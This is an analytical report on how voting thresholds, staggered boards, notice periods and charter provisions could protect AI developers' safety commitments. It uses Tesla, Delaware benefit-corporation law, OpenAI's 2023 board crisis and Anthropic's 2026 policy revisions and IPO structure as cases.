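Tesla's shareholders had voted to move to Texas five months before that ruling. Musk had called for the move after a Delaware judge struck down his 2018 pay package. The move needed a majority of the shares outstanding, which at 70.5% turnout was 70.9% of the votes cast. Support was in the mid-80s. A two-thirds rule would have required 94.6%, so the move would have failed. Tesla's shareholders could therefore put the company under another state's courts and laws with less support than they would have needed to shorten a director's term by a year.

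Tesla kept its staggered board and two-thirds rule when it moved to Texas by writing both into its new documents. It could probably have left them out. A new charter without the two-thirds rule would have needed only the majority that the conversion won anyway. The board had asked shareholders to end it in 2019, 2021 and 2022, but the rule's inclusion in the Texas documents makes it harder to believe that the board was desperate to remove it.

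Other shareholder protections weakened after the move. Under a Texas law passed in 2025, Tesla adopted a bylaw that stops shareholders with less than 3% of the company from suing its directors on its behalf. A proposal to repeal the bylaw won 25% of the votes, according to PRI's *Amend the Bylaws To Repeal 3% Derivative Suit Ownership Threshold*. Another 2025 law lets Texas companies require anyone submitting a shareholder proposal to hold at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the shares, and to seek support from holders of 67% of the voting power. *Tesla Inc* (2025), by the campaign group As You Sow, put a 3% stake in Tesla at roughly $30 billion and asked the board to seek shareholders' approval before adopting any such restriction.

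One shareholder proposal would have applied a two-thirds requirement to the directors, cancelling any board decision to adopt the new restrictions unless holders of two-thirds of the voting power ratified it within a year. It received 15.6% support, according to PRI's *Amend Article X of the Bylaws at Tesla Motors*.

A merger is another way around the two-thirds rule. According to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026), Tesla has been negotiating a possible merger with SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, and the deal would need the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares. Depending on how the companies structured the deal, Tesla's shareholders could end up owning stock in a company with a different charter.

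Shareholders cannot take either route alone, because the board has to approve a conversion or a merger. An AI developer's charter could close much of the gap by applying the same two-thirds threshold to any merger, conversion or other transaction that would remove or weaken the safety commitment. Without that provision, a hostile buyer would still need to persuade or replace the board, but a willing board and a bare majority of the shares could drop a commitment that was supposed to require a two-thirds vote to change.

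### Choosing a rule that can still be satisfied

The table applies other voting rules to two Tesla votes to show how much the outcome depends on which shares are used to calculate the percentage. The votes are the 2022 vote on two-year terms, which almost every voter supported, and the 2025 vote on ending the two-thirds rule, which divided voters.

| Rule | 2022: 99.6% of votes, about 63% of shares outstanding | 2025: about 59% of votes, 39.4% of shares outstanding |
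|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | Passes | Passes |
| Two-thirds of votes cast | Passes | Fails |
| Majority of shares outstanding | Passes | Fails |
| Two-thirds of shares outstanding | Fails | Fails |

Tesla's actual rule blocked both a change that few voters opposed and one that two in five rejected. The two rules in the middle would have let only the first pass. Either would work better for a company that wants a safety commitment to survive a narrow vote but remain open to a change with broad support.

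Another advantage of basing the two-thirds requirement on votes cast is that a single large holder finds it harder to block a change, which takes more than a third of the votes. At 75% turnout, a 15% stake is only a fifth of the votes. A 25% stake is exactly a third, so its owner could block a change if turnout were any lower. The weakness is that a small, organised group could decide the matter if few others vote.

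Delaware's ordinary requirement for charter amendments, a majority of the shares outstanding, already guards against that. A charter could also require two-thirds of the votes cast, which would be the harder test if turnout exceeded 75%. Otherwise, the majority of outstanding shares would still decide the outcome. At 70% turnout, opponents would need 20% of the outstanding shares to block a change, compared with just over 3.3% under Tesla's rule.

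The threshold matters less than whether it is measured against shares outstanding or votes cast, but a very high threshold can also block changes that most voters support. An 80% rule based on shares outstanding, like the one at Phillips 66, can't be met unless at least four-fifths of the shares vote. A company can raise turnout by paying for a campaign, as Tesla did in 2025, when it telephoned people who owned a single share. The board can therefore influence the outcome by campaigning harder for the changes it wants than for others.

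A company writing its charter before it goes public can't know what turnout will be ten years later, how brokers will be allowed to vote or how large its biggest shareholder's stake will become. At Tesla, the change in broker voting was enough on its own to defeat the 2022 amendments. A threshold based on votes cast depends far less on turnout or broker voting.

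## Delaware's two-thirds vote for leaving public benefit status, repealed in 2020

Tesla put its two-thirds rule in its own charter, but Delaware law once imposed a similar rule on every public benefit corporation. Between August 2013 and July 2020, such a company needed the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding stock to give up that status, even if its charter did not mention a vote. When the legislature repealed the requirement, every company that had relied on it lost the protection on the same day.

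A public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, is a for-profit company whose charter names a benefit to people other than its shareholders. Its directors must balance that benefit with the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of anyone the company materially affects.

### How the thresholds changed

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, which became law in July 2013, created the state's public benefit corporation. An existing company needed the approval of 90% of the outstanding shares of every class, including nonvoting classes, to adopt the form. Leaving required two-thirds of every class, counted the same way. The 90% requirement did not apply until a company had received payment for its stock, so the founders of a new company could choose the form without that vote.

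Counting votes separately for each class of stock gave small groups of shareholders a veto. For example, a founder could have issued a minor class of non-voting stock to a charity, and the company could not have given up public benefit status without the charity's agreement.

Senator Townsend's *Senate Bill 75* (2015) lowered the vote required to adopt public benefit status to two-thirds. The vote required to leave stayed at two-thirds, but the bill removed the requirement that each class of stock approve separately, so the charity in the example would have lost its veto. The Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 256* repealed both two-thirds requirements in 2020.

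| In force from | To adopt the form | To leave it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2013 | 90% of the outstanding shares of each class, voting or not | Two-thirds of the outstanding shares of each class, voting or not |
| 1 August 2015 | Two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock | Two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock |
| 16 July 2020 | Majority of the outstanding voting stock | Majority of the outstanding voting stock |

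Some later accounts misstate the original vote required to leave public benefit status, which the act set at two-thirds. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (Littenberg, Oldshue and Pifer, 2020), for example, puts it at 90%.

The repeal met almost no opposition. According to the legislative record in Plural Policy's *HB 341* (2020), the bill was introduced on 5 June, the House passed it by 40 votes to 1 and the Senate by 21 to 0, and the governor signed it on 16 July. From that day, the new voting requirement for leaving public benefit status applied to existing public benefit corporations as well as new ones.

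### Why Delaware made the status easier to leave

The main argument for repeal was that companies were reluctant to adopt a status they could not easily leave. Venture capital funds make money when they sell their stakes, often in a sale of the whole company. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020), a law firm's note, explained that some companies had avoided the form for fear that the two-thirds vote would worry such investors. Littenberg and colleagues, lawyers at Ropes & Gray who advised companies, reported that many investors in growing companies had pushed public benefit corporations to convert back before they would invest.

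The two-thirds vote did little to protect a private company's public benefit status against pressure from a new investor. If a few shareholders own all the shares and all want the investor's money, they can quickly reach two-thirds.

The law only partly justified the investors' worry. The two-thirds vote applied to a merger only if shareholders would receive shares or other equity in an ordinary company. A buyer that paid cash needed just the normal majority, and once it owned all the stock it could end the public benefit status by itself. The two-thirds requirement also didn't stop companies from going public. Laureate Education, a for-profit university group, listed as a public benefit corporation in 2017. The insurer Lemonade raised $319 million in its initial public offering at the start of July 2020, about two weeks before the governor signed the repeal.

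Companies had better reason to complain about the rules for adopting public benefit status. Jason Erb of CT Corporation, which helps businesses with compliance, said of the 90% vote, "Basically, you couldn't get anything passed", according to Technical.ly. Shareholders who did not vote for a conversion could also demand that a court value their shares and the company pay them that sum in cash. The 2015 amendments removed this right at most listed companies, but private companies still risked a large bill. Freshfields described the payment right and the two-thirds vote for adopting the status as deterrents to conversion, and the 2020 act abolished both.

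The old rules may have deterred Etsy, the online marketplace, from becoming a public benefit corporation. Etsy had to convert to keep its "B Corp" certificate, a private endorsement of its social and environmental performance. Mintz's *What Are My Exit Options As A Public Benefit Corporation?* (2020) noted that converting required the consent of two-thirds of the stock. Etsy instead gave up the certificate in 2017, calling conversion "a complicated and untested process for existing public companies".

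*The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, 2020) offers another explanation, that activist shareholders targeted Etsy after it missed its earnings targets and forced it to drop the plan. Under that pressure, Etsy might well have retreated even if a simple majority had been enough.

### Who joined and who left

Veeva Systems, which sells software to drug companies, became the first listed company to convert to a public benefit corporation. At a special meeting on 13 January 2021, 99% of voting shareholders supported the change, according to Veeva (2021). It took effect on 1 February. United Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, converted later that year.

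Cooley PubCo (2021), a law firm's blog, pointed out that Veeva had not needed the 2020 amendments. The share counts support this. Veeva had about 136 million class A shares and 15 million class B shares with ten votes each, so class B held 52% of the voting power. If every class B holder voted in favour, the proposal would have needed about 30% of the class A shares to reach two-thirds. Under the original 2013 rule, it would have needed 90% of the class A shares, so it could have failed on turnout alone, as Tesla's amendments did.

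But Veeva's shareholders were approving a status that a majority vote could later reverse. Some might have hesitated if reversal had required two-thirds, so the result doesn't show that the old requirement for leaving had been harmless.

Listed public benefit corporations became more common after the repeal. Littenberg and colleagues counted three in August 2020, and Wilson Sonsini's *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* (2022) counted 15 in January 2022. Wilson Sonsini, which had advised both Veeva and United Therapeutics, partly credited the simpler rules. But investors' enthusiasm for companies with a social purpose was also growing, as Littenberg and colleagues noted at the time. Delaware had also changed other rules along with the repeal, including strengthening directors' protection against lawsuits, so we can't tell from these counts how much the easier departure contributed.

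Departures from public benefit status are harder to track, because a small private company can amend its charter without announcing it. In 2026 the listed shoe company Allbirds asked its shareholders to vote on giving up the status. It had lost money for years and planned to sell its footwear business and move into electronics infrastructure. Quartr's *Allbirds (BIRD) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) records that the board proposed the change because of the sale.

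Allbirds is a reasonable example of a company that should be able to leave public benefit status easily, since a purpose written for a shoe company may make little sense after it stops selling shoes. Under the old rule, low turnout could have left it with an obsolete purpose that nobody wanted to defend. But a board can also change the business first and then cite that change as the reason to drop the purpose. The old vote would not have prevented the change of business, because it covered charter amendments and certain mergers but not asset sales.

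### Protection in a statute and protection in a charter

The repeal took less than six weeks, and shareholders of public benefit corporations had no vote on it. A company with its own two-thirds requirement in its charter would have kept it, because the ordinary majority applies unless the charter sets a higher threshold. Removing the requirement would have taken a proposal from the board and the same two-thirds vote of shareholders.

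A supermajority rule in a company's charter therefore protects its purpose from legislative changes better than a statutory default does. Lawmakers could still weaken the charter rule by amending Delaware's corporation law, which gives the rule its force. But that would interfere with terms that individual companies had chosen, so it would probably meet more resistance than a bill removing a default.

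An advantage of setting the two-thirds vote by statute was that founders could not bargain it away. They can delete a charter clause if an investor objects to it, but they could avoid the statutory vote only by abandoning the public benefit form altogether. Many investors pushed for that, according to Littenberg and colleagues, but some companies may have kept a protection that they would have traded away if they could. A rule set by law also spares founders from explaining to investors why they asked for something unusual.

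This history supports the idea that a supermajority rule is safer in a company's charter than in the statute, but someone has to put it there and keep it there through every round of fundraising.

### Does a strong commitment put companies off?

A rule that makes public benefit status hard to leave could plausibly deter companies from adopting it, but the evidence comes mostly from lawyers describing their clients and investors. These lawyers were in a good position to see deals that failed, but they did not measure how many companies stayed away because of the vote for leaving rather than the vote for joining, the payments to dissenting shareholders or unfamiliarity with public benefit corporations.

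Founders never needed a special vote to start a company as a public benefit corporation, so their choices before 2020 are a partial test of whether the vote for leaving was a serious deterrent. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon reported that the number of benefit corporations across the United States had doubled in a year to more than 10,000, and that venture capital funds regularly invested in them. Almost all the states with such laws had a two-thirds vote like Delaware's, so this growth suggests that the vote was not a serious deterrent. However, most of these companies were small, and many would never have sought investors who worried about selling.

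A strong rule can do less good than a weak one if it deters enough companies from adopting it. Suppose ten companies adopt a status that is hard to leave, and eight still have it a decade later. If an easier version attracts 30 companies and half of them leave in the same period, 15 remain. Someone who wanted public benefit status to spread could therefore sincerely support making it easier to leave.

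Counting companies is less useful for AI because a few developers build the most capable models, and whether they keep their commitments matters much more than whether dozens of smaller companies do. An easier rule helps if a leading developer would refuse any purpose that took a two-thirds vote to remove, since a weaker commitment is better than none, but it needlessly reduces protection if the developer would have accepted that vote anyway. The 2020 law at least lets each company choose a higher vote, and a developer that does so reveals more about its intentions than one that the law binds automatically.

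### Which vote would end an AI developer's public benefit status

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* no longer requires a special vote to leave public benefit status. By default, an AI developer organised under it can drop the status if its board proposes a charter amendment and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve. The same majority can rewrite the stated benefit while keeping the status. Both changes required a two-thirds vote before 2020.

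Unvoted shares count against a proposal to leave public benefit status, as at Tesla. At 75% turnout, the proposal now needs two-thirds of the votes cast, compared with almost 89% under the old rule.

A charter can require more than the statute does, so the rule at each developer, including Anthropic, depends on its own documents. A charter could restore the two-thirds vote, or revive the 2013 approach by giving a separate class of stock a veto. It could also cover cash mergers and sales of the business, which the old law missed. But a supermajority vote gives little lasting protection against a cash buyer, because the buyer is the only shareholder after the purchase. Only a right held by someone else, for example through a class of stock the buyer cannot acquire, would still restrain the buyer.

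Even a voting threshold that nobody could meet would protect only the words in the charter, which are often vague. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon read the stated purposes of 13 public benefit corporations, including the three then publicly traded and some of the largest backed by venture capital. They found only one purpose that could be measured objectively, a lender's promise to lend to students from low-income backgrounds. Lemonade's charter, as quoted by Littenberg and colleagues, promised insurance products "where charitable giving is a core feature" but did not specify how much the company would give.

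Directors also have wide discretion in pursuing the purpose. The law treats them as having struck a proper balance if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a sensible person could approve. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, and at a listed company they must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A member of the public harmed by an unsafe model could not use this law to enforce the company's purpose.

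An AI developer whose charter promised to develop AI "for the benefit of humanity" could therefore weaken its safety framework considerably and remain a public benefit corporation. Its directors would only have to argue that the new framework still served humanity, perhaps on the grounds that a safer company had to keep up with its competitors. A two-thirds vote would constrain them only if the charter specified the safeguard itself.

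## OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2026: changes made without an election

Staggered terms and shareholder votes restrain a company only when a change requires winning an election or amending the charter. OpenAI lost most of its board within days in November 2023, although no shareholder could vote its directors out. Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise in February 2026 after its management proposed doing so.

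### Four days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six board members made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The other two members were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who lost his position as chair and resigned from the company that evening.

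By Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of D'Angelo and two newcomers, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats as part of the agreement. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes the reversal to the employees' revolt and heavy pressure from investors.

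Apart from Sutskever, none of the employees or investors applying that pressure had a vote on the board. The directors ran a nonprofit parent founded in 2015 as a corporation without stock, according to the certificate in OpenAI (2017). Investors had put their money into a business that the nonprofit controlled. Formally, the four directors were harder to remove than the members of any staggered board, who eventually face an election. That didn't help them, because the staff could leave immediately and take much of the company's value with them.

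Staggered terms would have changed nothing in those four days, since directors can resign at any time. Staggering might even have helped the winning side by protecting the new directors for the rest of the terms they took over.

A two-thirds rule for dismissing the chief executive would have allowed the decision, since four of the six directors voted for it. A rule requiring five votes would have blocked it unless Brockman or Altman himself had voted in favour. On a board that includes executives, a high threshold for every major decision can protect management from the directors who are supposed to oversee it.

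A compulsory delay before Altman's return would probably have made things worse for the directors, because employees could have accepted Microsoft's open offer during the waiting period. Circon similarly lost sales staff during its long takeover fight. A delay before the dismissal might have been more useful. It would have given the directors time to explain their reasons to staff and investors, but it would also have given Altman time to organise against them.

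The crisis is better evidence about how boards lose power than about how companies drop safety commitments. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal, although Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened. The crisis also complicates the hope that employees will defend a safety commitment by threatening to leave, because nearly all of OpenAI's staff made that threat to bring back a chief executive whom the board no longer trusted.

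### How fast OpenAI's foundation can replace directors

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it while owning about 26% of the equity. That control comes from a special class of shares, Class N. Under a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the foundation alone appoints the company's directors while it holds those shares, and can also remove them. Delaware News (2025) lists the same powers among the commitments that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured before agreeing not to oppose the reorganisation.

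Neither state's terms require a supermajority or a notice period for removing a director. Unless the company's certificate or the foundation's bylaws add such a requirement, a simple majority of the foundation's directors could replace the company's whole board in a day. Both states describe only the power to appoint as "sole", so other stockholders may also be able to remove directors, but they could not choose the replacements.

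This arrangement is nearly the opposite of a staggered board. It lets a foundation that cares about the mission act before the company's directors can do much damage, but a foundation that had stopped caring could act just as fast. Staff and investors would now have to win over the foundation's own directors, who can resign as easily as their predecessors did in 2023.

For now the power may have little independent force, because the same people hold most of the seats on both boards. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported in 2025 that the two boards were virtually identical. Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the final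 terms were stronger than earlier proposals, but she worried that the potential profits would dazzle directors who serve on both boards.

OpenAI did accept a notice period for changes to its structure. The foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of the following:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the mission in the company's charter
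- a charter amendment that ends its sole right to appoint directors, or that materially reduces its other Class N rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The notice counts as filed only once it includes all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to review the plan at the foundation's expense.

If the events of 2023 happened again, the board could still change over a weekend, but the new directors would have to wait three weeks before rewriting the mission. This clause gives the attorney general time to object or go to court, but not a veto. OpenAI cannot cancel the requirement alone, because the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing.

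The memorandum also protects the safety committee, which can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The foundation must tell the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period for such a change. A board could therefore weaken the committee soon after giving notice.

### What Anthropic promised about pausing

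Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The safeguards came in levels, and a model that crossed a set capability threshold needed the next level up. Under version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last before the 2026 rewrite, if a model in training became as capable as one that needed the third level of security before that security was in place, Anthropic would "pause training" until it was. If Anthropic could not make a model already in use safe enough, it would withdraw the model or, for a security failure, delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

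Anthropic put the third-level safeguards into operation in May 2025, so the remaining risk of a pause came from the higher levels rather than the explicit pause clause. Anthropic had barely defined those levels, but it had promised to specify the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if it could not implement the safeguards.

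A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act. The original 2023 exception had covered only an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic broadened the exception in 2024.

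Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise. It separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do from a more demanding set it recommends for the whole industry.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying development | If the required safeguards were missing, unless Anthropic used the footnote | For highly capable models, if Anthropic has a clear lead or if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards |
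| Plans for stronger safeguards | Requirements tied to capability thresholds | Public goals that are "not hard commitments", and regular reports on risk |
| Going ahead partly because competitors' models are also risky | Anthropic could lower its requirements | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report |
| Approving changes to the policy | The board, in consultation with the Trust | The same |
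| Publishing changes | Before they take effect | On or before the day they take effect |

Anthropic has promised to delay in only two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes the lead is significant. If competitors have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. It has not promised to delay in the situation it considers likely, where capable competitors have weak safeguards.

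Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. They were at first unhappy with the revision, mainly because losing the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They later viewed it more favourably because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and because the new risk reports also cover some models that the company uses only internally.

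Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* softened the change slightly, with two statements that do not oblige the company to do anything. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. By version 3.4, in July, it had also written that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its commitments did not cover.

### Who approved the change

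Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, had to propose the change. The board then decided under the same rule as in 2023, which gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a right to be consulted but no vote on the text. The revision did not depend on new directors or owners, so a staggered board would not have delayed it.

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, recounts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he began pushing for it in February 2025. The change took about a year, which is also how much time staggering adds to a contest for control of a board. Karnofsky wrote that "we can revise anytime" did not describe his experience at all. But the delay came from drafting the policy and persuading colleagues, and a management team that was more united or in more of a hurry could have finished much sooner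 under the same rules.

Many people outside the company thought that Anthropic had bound itself more tightly. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. The critic argued that a promise Anthropic could change at any time had never been a commitment. Another wrote that people had based career decisions on it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause unilaterally.

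The critics were right about the legal position. Any reader of the policy could have found the footnote and the amendment clause, but a company that lets people believe a promise is locked in gets credit for that without accepting the restrictions. It is therefore important to be precise about which ways of locking in a promise were available.

### Requiring more directors to agree

Anthropic could have required a supermajority of its directors for any change that weakened the policy. On a board of seven, the size of Anthropic's in November 2026, a two-thirds rule would require five votes, so three directors could block a change. A supermajority rule could have stopped the February revision only if the directors were divided over it.

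A rule like this also has to work when directors resign. Suppose four directors want to weaken the policy and three object. If the rule counts only directors in office and one objector resigns, six directors remain and four votes are enough. If the rule counts all seven seats, the four still need a fifth vote, which they can get by filling the empty seat with an ally. OpenAI's experience suggests that determined staff and investors might obtain such a resignation within days. The rule is safer if someone outside the board fills the vacancy, as the Trust does for some of Anthropic's seats.

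It is hard to decide which changes count as weakening, because Anthropic has made two changes that loosened a requirement but may still have been sensible. In 2024 it lengthened the maximum gap between some of its model tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had made teams test often instead of testing well. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third-level safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, saying that the dangers in question did not justify protection against them.

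Revisions can also tighten some rules and loosen others. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. It also stopped promising the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions.

If a majority of the board decides what counts as weakening the policy, that majority can avoid the supermajority rule by calling a change neutral. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already uses a better approach for redactions. A risk report counts as "significantly redacted" if any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust thinks so, and for the most capable models that judgment makes an outside review mandatory. A company could likewise let any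 two directors, or an outside body, declare that a proposed change weakens the policy and needs the higher vote.

### Making the board wait

A notice period would require the company to publish a weakening change some weeks before it took effect. Version 2.2 came close, requiring Anthropic to publish each new version before any change took effect, but an hour's notice would have been enough. Version 3.0, the February rewrite, allows publication on the same day and so removed even that small guarantee. This shows how easily a board can drop a procedural rule when it revises the rest of a policy.

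Notice is useful only if someone can act on it. Employees could object, journalists and governments could ask questions, and a body that appoints directors could warn the board or start replacing its members. OpenAI's staff organised an almost unanimous protest over one weekend, so 30 days would give a workforce that cared ample time to object. The notice would be of little use if most employees supported the change or owned stock whose value depended on it.

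A delay before policy changes take effect causes more confusion when a company revises its policy often. After version 3.0, Anthropic issued four more versions in 134 days, 27 to 43 days apart. With a 60-day notice period, it would have published each new version before the previous one took effect. A company could avoid most of that confusion by delaying only changes that weaken the policy. It should exempt stricter safeguards anyway, because a two-month wait would postpone protection against newly discovered dangers.

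### Putting the lock out of the board's reach

The strength of either rule depends on where the company writes it. If a supermajority requirement appears only in the policy, a simple majority of directors can delete the requirement and then weaken the policy at the same meeting. The table applies the Delaware rules on bylaws and charters to each option. The times for shareholder votes assume the votes are available. A private company with a few large shareholders could collect their written consents in days.

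| Brake | Who can undo it | How fast | Cost if the commitment is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermajority of directors, in the policy | A simple majority of directors | One board meeting | Very little |
| Supermajority of directors, in the bylaws | Shareholders, or the directors if the charter lets them amend bylaws | One meeting | A minority of directors can keep a bad rule |
| Supermajority of directors, in the charter | The same supermajority of directors, plus shareholders | Weeks or months | The same, with no easy way round the minority |
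| Notice period, in the policy | A simple majority of directors | One board meeting | At most the length of the notice |
| Notice period, in an agreement with a regulator | The company and the regulator together | As long as the regulator takes to agree | At most the length of the notice |
| The safeguard itself, in the charter | The board and holders of a majority of the outstanding stock | Weeks or months | The company must follow it until both agree to change it |

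Writing the pause commitment into the charter would have been the most drastic choice, and it might have protected the commitment less than its supporters expected. Anthropic's board would have needed shareholders' approval to drop the commitment, but most shareholders would probably have given it, because a long pause would have cost them a great deal of money. A shareholder vote is a useful check on directors when shareholders are more cautious than the directors, and there is little reason to expect that of investors in an AI company. Someone with different interests, such as a trust or a public official, would have needed the power to block the change.

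The agreement with California shows that a company can give a public official part of that role without handing over the decision. It covers OpenAI's mission and control, not the text of its safety framework. A developer could sign a similar agreement requiring notice before it weakens the framework itself, and its board could not repeal the notice requirement along with the safeguard. An agency would have to agree to sign, and a later official might release the company from the agreement.

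### Anthropic's case against locks

Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company bound to pause would have to do so even if it believed that pausing would make the world more dangerous.

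Anthropic also found that its thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared before such studies could finish. When Anthropic wrote the policy in 2023, it hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act together. But evidence this uncertain persuades few people, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

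Some of the later requirements may have been impossible to meet. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause.

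Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had could have forced a pause. He did not think Anthropic had made an unreasonable call, but he wanted to remove the temptation. A charter clause that made pausing compulsory would have strengthened it. Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they could still have avoided a compulsory pause by judging the model less capable. Such a clause needs someone independent to judge whether the model is dangerous, because otherwise it gives the company a reason to conclude that it isn't.

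The people making these arguments have a stake in the answer. A LessWrong commenter complained that few critics had mentioned how much Anthropic's leaders, and Karnofsky through his marriage, stood to gain from the company's stock market listing. Anthropic had also foreseen the competitive problem and written an exception for it into the policy years earlier. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when needed, but it would then have had to admit publicly that the overall danger was serious. Karnofsky thought this option was defensible, but he expected that nobody would be alarmed and that other developers would learn they could drop commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He also thought that staff could not work well under two incompatible plans.

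Anthropic's experience is a strong argument against fixing technical requirements in a charter. In 2023 it could not have known which tests would be informative or which safeguards would be achievable three years later, and a charter would have preserved its mistakes. The experience also suggests that a policy can change behaviour even if it isn't locked in. Karnofsky credits the old version with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. He attributes this less to the threat of a pause than to everyone in the company knowing that its leaders had publicly committed to the goal.

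The same reasons are much weaker as arguments against slowing the decision itself. Karnofsky wanted the rewrite to happen faster because the old policy was distorting the company's work every day, so even a short delay would have done some harm. But the public first saw the new policy on the day it took effect in February 2026. After a year of preparation, a 60-day notice period would have lengthened the process by about a sixth and let critics make their case while the directors could still change their minds. Karnofsky wants "some friction" in future revisions, though less than he faced, and hopes people will judge each change on its merits.

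## Anthropic's charter as a public company: a staggered board that begins when the founders leave

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and opened 34% above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Under the company's new charter, the board will become staggered, with three groups of directors serving three-year terms, only after most of the seven co-founders have left. Until then, two special shares prevent outside investors from winning a majority of the seats.

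### Who elects the directors now

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock. In the table, "general vote" means the vote on matters that go to shareholders at large, including the election of some directors.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
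| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A holding company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic has seven directors. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the general vote elects three of them and the Trust elects four. In practice the founders choose the three, because their Class F shares carry a majority of the general vote on their own.

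That majority does not depend on how much of the company the founders own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), and together the seven own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they could do so without losing any Class F votes. Anthropic warned investors that Class A shareholders would usually have no influence on the result of a vote.

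The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F votes. That takes four founders while all seven belong to the holding company, but would take only two once three are left. If the founders can't agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

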